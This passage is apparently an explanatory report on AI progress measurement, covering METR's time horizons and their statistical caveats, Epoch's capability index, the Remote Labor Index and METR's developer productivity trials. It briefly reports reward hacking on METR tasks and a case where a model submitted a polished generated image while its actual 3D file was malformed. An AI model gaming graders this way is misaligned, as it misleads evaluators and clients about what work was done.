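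The shape of the logistic curve also affects the result. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The real data included some unexpected failures on easy tasks, and the curve could only fit them by sloping gently. Without those failures, the curve became steeper, which moved the 50% point to shorter tasks and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

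METR tried several other reasonable curves. For recent models, these lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR concluded that most reasonable choices give results within its published confidence intervals, and that the selection of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistical method.

Reward hacking can also inflate the estimates. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for it and corrects the scores. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

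### How long does a task really take?

Human times are uncertain even for tasks that people completed. METR calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For lengths estimated by researchers rather than timed, the factor is four. A task estimated at eight hours could easily take a person three hours or 20.

The tasks rated longest probably include many whose length METR overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam probably include many who were lucky. The errors therefore don't average out at the top of the range, and they make the best models look better than they are. METR's rough correction would reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

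METR's choice to use only the times of people who succeeded works in the opposite direction. In the original study, about half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed. If one engineer solves a problem in two hours and another gives up after six, METR would rate it as a two-hour task, although a typical engineer might need much longer. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the failed attempts included. Models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, about as much as METR suggests lowering them to account for errors in task length.

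### Unfamiliar testers and tidy tasks

METR's testers had to work on problems they had never seen, whereas programmers usually know the code they are changing. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and the code's maintainers took to make a small number of real changes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted and were lower than the maintainers' times predicted.

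If the same ratio applied generally, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between 27 and 96 minutes. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for experts who know the project. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon is therefore more impressive to a company that would otherwise hire a contractor than to one whose own engineers know the program well.

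METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. How solutions are graded also matters, as METR found when project maintainers reviewed models' SWE-bench solutions.

METR's main reply is that models improved about as fast on the messier half of its tasks as on the tidier half. If that holds more widely, messiness delays when models can do a given kind of work but does not stop progress towards it. However, even METR's messy tasks are graded automatically, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out slower progress on the work needed to automate an engineer's job. Naam argues that progress on such work is much slower, because the horizons OpenAI and Google have reported for real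 work inside their companies are far below METR's trend.

### Does each doubling mean the same improvement?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. If nearly every model solves a task, for example, the task is probably easy for AI, however long it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian then fitted a flexible curve to show how this difficulty changes with human time.

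In METR's task set, difficulty for AI barely increases as task length goes from about 2 to 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph.

The flat stretch mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The new method also predicted results better on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had kept out of the calculation, so it appears to be a real improvement.

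In the same analysis, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures. If attempts were independent and METR's curve gave the right probabilities, the figure would be about 60%. This agrees with METR's description of GPT-5 and confirms that a 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to minutes, and rescaled them to fit METR's graph, the points nearly matched METR's. The graph therefore seems to be a good record of how models' software ability has grown, even where the number of minutes is misleading. But nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again there, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises faster there, real improvements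 could look small.

### Why the growth rate is more certain than the horizons

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, examined how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. Accounting for it widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If all the human times were off by as much as people differ in speed, every horizon would be 2.3 times longer or shorter. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

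An error shared by all the tasks doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. A rise from one hour to two would then be a rise from 30 minutes to an hour, which is still one doubling over the same period. Kwa and colleagues had made a similar argument in the original study, where they said they were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any model's horizon.

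An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, who would have finished faster than typical professionals. The public data don't show whether this happened. If it did, METR underestimated the times for the longest tasks especially, and horizons grew even faster than it reported.

The robustness check also keeps METR's tasks the same, and changing them affects the doubling time more. The January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, half the 143 days they found for METR's own tasks over a similar period. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench tasks are too low. The doubling time is therefore well established for METR's tasks,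 but other tasks, even software ones, can give a noticeably different figure.

### Using the trend to make forecasts

From the start, METR has presented the trend as a way to forecast AI progress. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) argued that if the trend continued to the end of the decade, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own. The paper estimated that the horizon would pass one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

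The strongest argument for such forecasts is that fast exponential growth makes errors in the starting point less important. If METR's horizons were ten times too long, models would be 3.3 doublings behind where they appear to be, a delay of almost two years at the original pace or one year at the pace METR reported in November. Even the 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers would mean a delay of only about 15 months at the newer pace.

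The assumed doubling time matters more. Going from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. Models would get there around September 2027 if their horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in mid-2028 if it returned to doubling every seven months. Both dates assume tasks like METR's and a 50% success rate, so they don't predict when AI could do a month of an experienced engineer's ordinary work.

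Forecasters who departed from the trend have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited arguments that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached just over two hours that month. Greenblatt concluded that growth in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

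In January 2026 Cotra used the trend to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came out, and Cotra decided that the forecast had been much too cautious and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours in November is close to the first forecast and far below the second. This is only a rough test, because Cotra was predicting results on tasks like those in the older set and METR used harder ones. Still, the result suggests that one noisy estimate is a poor reason to abandon a trend based on many models.

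Cotra also questions whether the time horizon will remain meaningful for much longer tasks. A team can divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them at the same time, whereas one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish because each step depends on the last. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to take on projects of any size, with some agents managing others.

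Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested rating very long tasks by how many days or weeks a large team would need, instead of how long one person would need.

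## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Remote Labor Index: whether coding gains extend to other work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) both cover more than programming. The ECI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. The RLI measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects, such as animations and floor plans, at least as well as a professional. Models that are good at coding are usually good at other tasks too. The best RLI score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Researchers disagree about how much of this wider progress comes from coding skill and how much from separate work on each field.

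### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few benchmarks stay useful for long, so it is hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. Epoch AI's solution, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, is to put models and benchmarks on one scale. It resembles item-response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. From a large table of scores, software estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get:

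expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 140. A model with a capability of 150 should score 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, on it. If that model scores 27% on the harder benchmark, the harder benchmark's difficulty is 160. A later model might get almost everything right on the easier benchmark and score 50% on the harder one, which would put its capability at 160, ten points above the earlier model's, even though the easier benchmark can no longer measure it. Real scores never fit the formula this neatly, so the software finds the values that best fit the whole table of scores and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

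Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal capability if they are close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range of capability.

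The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the index's launch, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ and points out that the size of each step depends on the assumptions behind the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem with the minutes in which METR measures time horizons.

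The index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines. If a company trains its models to do well on particular tests, the models' ECI scores will be too high, and a model that is excellent in one narrow field can get a low score. Companies may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

### How closely coding scores track scores in other fields

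Epoch AI has measured how similarly different benchmarks rank models. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else, then calculated a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if both rank the models in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same group and 0.68 for pairs from different groups. These figures pool all the groups, so the correlation between coding and other fields might be somewhat higher or lower than 0.68.

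Release dates account for part of this agreement. METR's results run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. Similarly, among pupils aged 6 to 16, the better readers also tend to be the faster runners because they are older, and most of that correlation would disappear among pupils of the same age. Comparing only recent models would be fairer, but there are few of them.

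Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a method for finding the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One such sum accounted for about half of the variation. Its weights were similar for science questions (0.30), the coding test Aider polyglot (0.29) and a mathematics contest (0.28), and a little lower for SWE-bench Verified (0.23). A model that did better than average on one of these usually did better on the others.

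This result may reflect a single underlying ability, so that anything that improves coding improves the rest. Or the abilities may be unrelated, and companies improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Each new model then gets more practice in code, mathematics and office work, and all its scores rise together. Scores from finished models can't be used to tell which explanation is right. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way except for the amount of code, then compare them in fields such as law or medicine.

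After removing the main pattern from the data, Epoch AI found mostly noise, apart from a weaker pattern in which some models were good at operating computers but bad at video and very hard mathematics. The five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and without separate work on advanced mathematics, its models were not exceptional at it. This suggests that the abilities are at least partly separate, but Epoch AI considers it weak evidence, and the pattern was only borderline significant.

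Among newer models of about the same age, the best one for programming is not always the best for other work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On Epoch AI's indices for single fields, which use the same scale, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

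### Epoch's study of acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 acceleration study tracked four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It then tested how well each curve predicted held-back results, mainly from the following six months.

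Progress sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady exponential growth would have appeared as a straight line. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions across these measures. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate.

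The three measures overlap, so their agreement is less impressive. METR's tasks are mostly software, and the ECI includes many coding and mathematics benchmarks, some of which are also in the mathematics index. Epoch AI wanted measures from other fields, but a benchmark can show a change in the pace of progress only if it covers several generations of models. Companies had concentrated their training on programming and mathematics, but at about the same time they made other changes, such as letting models reason at length and use more computing power for each answer. The study cannot separate the effects of those changes from that of verifiable rewards.

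WeirdML is also a programming test with automatic grading, yet a single straight line fitted its results best. Unless a change of pace went undetected because there were few early results, a verifiable reward is not enough for fast progress.

### Time horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared more fields by applying the time-horizon method to existing benchmarks and to records of Tesla's self-driving software.

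| Field | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or browsing websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving cars | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR's software tasks were in the middle of the leading group, so coding was not an outlier among these intellectual tasks. But mathematics contests and science questions, like software tasks, have answers that a computer can check, so the comparison does not show that legal or managerial work was improving as quickly. METR points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks test few of the skills those jobs need.

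Models were about two years further behind at operating a computer than at coding, although a computer can usually check both kinds of work. Poor tools may have been part of the reason. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but OSWorld was almost its only evidence about fields with short time horizons.

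These estimates are rough. For some benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its software tasks. The method did not work for questions about videos, because video length had little to do with difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos 30 to 60 minutes long. The levels are also out of date, at least for software, where METR's latest figure is up to 27 hours.

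### The argument that code and mathematics are outliers

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on open-ended work. They doubt that the usual tests show how close AI is to automating AI research, because most use tasks where success is easy to check, which would make automation look closer than it is.

Kapoor and colleagues' own evidence comes from CRUX, a series of open-ended evaluations. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. This is good evidence that AI performance on open-ended work lags behind, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing that would take results from several generations of models, which they plan to collect. METR's judgment tasks also suggest that models are behind on such work but improving.

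Verifiable rewards could explain a gap, since a program can be tested quickly but a business plan may take years to succeed or fail. AI companies are investing heavily in practice tasks for particular industries. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for separate abilities than the pattern it found in Claude's scores. If practice in code improved everything else, companies would have less reason to pay for these tasks, though Epoch AI adds that they might do so even if skills transferred well. If skills transfer badly, AI can still improve in many fields, but each improvement costs money, and progress depends on continued investment.

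### The argument that coding skill carries over

Coding may also teach models skills that are useful in other work. To repair a program, a model has to divide a problem into parts, keep track of details, test its guesses and recover from mistakes. An engineer checking a bridge design or an accountant tracing an error does much the same. OpenAI's success at the 2025 informatics Olympiad with general reasoning models suggests that some skills carry over from general training to programming, but it doesn't show that learning to program improves other work.

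Coding skill also helps with other work more directly, because a great deal of office and design work ends in a computer file, and a model can often write a short program to produce that file. It can build a spreadsheet, draw a chart or construct a 3D object without using a mouse. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) discusses APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law. The scaffold for these tasks gives models 79 tools, many of which duplicate what well-known Python libraries do. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would score higher if they could write Python themselves, as they do in a coding agent such as Claude Code.

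In 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created the RLI, tested GPT-5 in two ways. It completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked mainly through typed commands and 0.8% when it used a screen and mouse, a difference of about two projects. By 2026 the Center for AI Safety was running Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents, so a model that is better at controlling one has an advantage even on a design project.

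Models have also improved quickly at some non-coding work that is not graded automatically. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing, that take professionals about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 the best model had won or tied 74% of these comparisons. This result is difficult to explain if models improve only at work that a computer can check. It does not show that coding practice caused the improvement, since companies also train models directly on writing and research.

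### The Remote Labor Index: projects and judges

The RLI is a useful check on coding results because it contains little conventional software engineering. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them collected by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the files the freelancer started with and the finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633 because a few projects were very large. In one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours using a set of photographs to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

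Judges have to be able to see or hear the result in a web browser, so Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, which is work on the part of a website's software that users do not see. They also excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, and many involve design, video, audio or architecture. Brand and Burnham point out that models are weaker at this kind of work than at text. The RLI may therefore understate what models can do in other remote jobs, such as report writing.

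Three people compare each AI submission with the freelancer's work and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass, called the automation rate, is the RLI's main score. In the first round, 46% of submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete (one video ran eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client wanted) and 18% contained corrupted files.

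The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every submission failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of submissions at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every submission the judges had accepted, which protects better against inflated scores. They expected agreement to fall as AI work improved and the decisions became harder.

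*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes an attempt to replace human judges, who are slow, with an AI agent. The agent opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. After the researchers had adjusted it to match the human results for older models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

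This failure supports part of the argument that code is an outlier. A model trained with such a judge could earn rewards by faking pictures. But the judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90), so even an unreliable judge might provide some useful signal.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When Mazeika and colleagues published the RLI in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 4.2%. In July the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

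Part of the rise came from better working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only an hour for each project and lacked much of the software they needed. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists a spending limit of $30. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Each agent also revised its work after a second agent criticised it as a demanding client might.

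The models themselves seem to have mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.8% even though the developers had already extended the time limit and installed more software. In July, three models worked under similar conditions, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 and two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5. Fable 5's larger budget may explain some of its lead, although the Center for AI Safety chose the budgets so that few projects would reach the limit.

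The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons from these results, extending METR's comparison of fields to a much broader mix of work, but could not because models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. How long this kind of work takes a person is therefore a poor guide to what AI will be able to do next. For example, a professional may quickly transcribe a piece of music that a model can't transcribe, while a model can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

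### Comparing the pace with coding benchmarks

Odds of success (successes per failure) are a better measure than percentage points for comparing gains on the RLI with gains on coding benchmarks, because a model that already scores 80% has only 20 points left to gain. In the ECI's formula, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the starting score.

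| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% (December 2025) | 97% (September 2026) | 8.5-fold |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 43.6% (autumn 2025) | 80.3% (June 2026) | 5.3-fold |
| RLI | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 7.3-fold |
| RLI | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 27-fold |

Over roughly nine months, the odds rose about as much on the RLI as on the coding benchmarks, and they nearly quadrupled again between July and November. The comparison is approximate because a benchmark with a steep slope shows a larger increase for the same gain in capability. Better working conditions also raised the RLI scores, and leaked answers probably raised some coding scores.

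Comparing the same two models on both kinds of work avoids some of these problems. Digital Applied (2026) lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 88.6% for Opus 4.8 and 95.0% for Fable 5, which means Fable 5's odds of success were 2.4 times as high. On the RLI, they were 2.1 times as high. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also ranked in the same order on the RLI as on SWE-Bench Pro. Coding and RLI results match less closely for newer models. Opus 5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra on Multi-step SWE, but the two scored about the same on the RLI.

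RLI scores have risen at a pace similar to coding scores, from a much lower starting point. They would have barely moved if fast progress were limited to work that a computer can check. Coding benchmarks therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to how fast AI is improving at the kind of paid freelance work in the RLI, but not to how much of it AI can already do. In mid-2026, Fable 5 could solve 95% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and complete 16% of the RLI's freelance projects.

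The RLI is a weak test of Kapoor and colleagues' claim about open-ended work. Its projects are hard for a computer to grade, but a client has already decided what to make and supplied the necessary files. Brand and Burnham therefore think high scores on the RLI and similar benchmarks would change how people work without replacing them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

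Epoch AI has tried to get closer to a whole job by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the background information themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a repeat of the exercise in November with six models, including the two with the highest ECI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

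## METR's trials with experienced developers

Most benchmarks test a model working alone, so they do not show whether programmers finish their own work sooner with its help. METR has tried to measure this with randomized trials, in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI help. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In a second trial, which began that August, AI seemed to save a little time. But by then so many developers were unwilling to work without AI that METR stopped trusting the results.

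### How the 2025 trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, about two and a half times as many as the projects in SWE-bench.

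Each developer listed work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and tried to split anything that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

When AI was allowed, the developers could choose any tool, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI, including automatic code completion, but could still use search engines. METR paid them $150 an hour and gave them basic training in Cursor. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

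The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They defined each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. This avoids a problem with counting lines of code or pull requests, which can rise when AI leads people to write longer code or submit their work in smaller pieces, even if they get no more done.

### A speedup of 0.84

Developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. This is a speedup of 0.84, calculated as time without AI divided by time with AI (100/119). METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, or a speedup of 0.98 to 0.72. The true effect could therefore have been close to zero, but the large saving that most people expected is very unlikely.

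The 19% figure is adjusted for chance differences between the tasks assigned to be done with and without AI. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but the developers had predicted, before the coin flips, that those tasks would take slightly longer even without AI. Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical method that in effect compares tasks of similar predicted length. The size of the correction shows how much chance can affect a trial of 246 tasks, although other reasonable methods also showed a slowdown.

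The figure measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In the recordings that METR labelled in detail, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the tasks where they were allowed to use it.

### What developers and experts believed

Before the tasks began, the developers expected AI to save them time, and after the trial they still thought it had. Becker and colleagues also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts money for accurate predictions of the result, but their predictions were even further off than the developers'.

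| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Economists | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation between predicted and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The effect of AI is harder to judge from experience, because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

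The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement is a reason to doubt other productivity claims, many of which are self-reported. In a later survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent in early 2026 reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

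The same people estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was under way. This does not contradict the trial, since the respondents did different work and the survey question was about value. But there are signs of exaggeration. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

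### Why AI slowed the developers down

The screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Checking and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They were also idle for a slightly larger share of the time.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is the developers' optimism about AI. They could have stopped using it when it wasted their time, but they thought it was helping.

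Another is that the developers already knew the code well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. One said of a specialised part of a project that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". By contrast, a developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when somebody changes the code) thought AI had saved three hours.

The models were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions in Cursor. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and starting again by hand.

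Another explanation is that models did worse in very large programs, where they sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. The last is that they lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it.

Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. An unfamiliar editor does not explain the slowdown either, since developers who worked in similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when AI was allowed.

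AI might also have led the developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what would be expected if extra work explained the slowdown. Becker and colleagues warn that all these comparisons use small parts of the data and are only suggestive.

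One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. The maintainer completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed. The agents did not follow the project's conventions when writing tests, despite many examples in neighbouring folders. A carefully refined prompt could produce three or four good tests in a row before the agent went wrong and the maintainer had to start a new session. On another task, Google's Gemini's answers kept including a constant that was not in the web standard, because older features had constants like it.

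The maintainer found repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. That may help explain why slower work could feel faster. The maintainer doubted that inexperience with agents caused much of the slowdown, but expected better results from running several agents at once than from watching one.

### What the first trial establishes

The trial is good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 did not save time for experts making small changes to large projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues do not claim that this holds for most software work, and they note that their results are consistent with the tools saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

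A difference in how task length is measured also helps reconcile the result with benchmark scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, based on how long tasks take people new to the code. The trial's tasks took about two hours, but the developers doing them already knew the code. On a few changes to METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio applied to the trial, its typical task would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, far beyond what the model could reliably do alone.

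In early tests on some of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a change right but left out documentation or tests, or broke formatting rules. Such a change might pass a benchmark's tests, but the developer would still have to finish it.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In this trial, 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller or less mature than those in the first trial. METR again chose at random whether developers could use AI for each task, but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex became much more common among open-source developers during 2025.

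| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04 |

The estimates for both groups in the second trial suggest that AI saved time, but both confidence intervals include zero. The returning developers' result looks much better than the first trial's, but the two are hard to compare because only 10 of the original 16 developers took part, they had more experience with AI by then, and they may have chosen different kinds of tasks.

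METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest. When METR announced the results in February 2026, it called them "only very weak evidence" about how much the benefit had grown.

### How missing tasks hide a benefit

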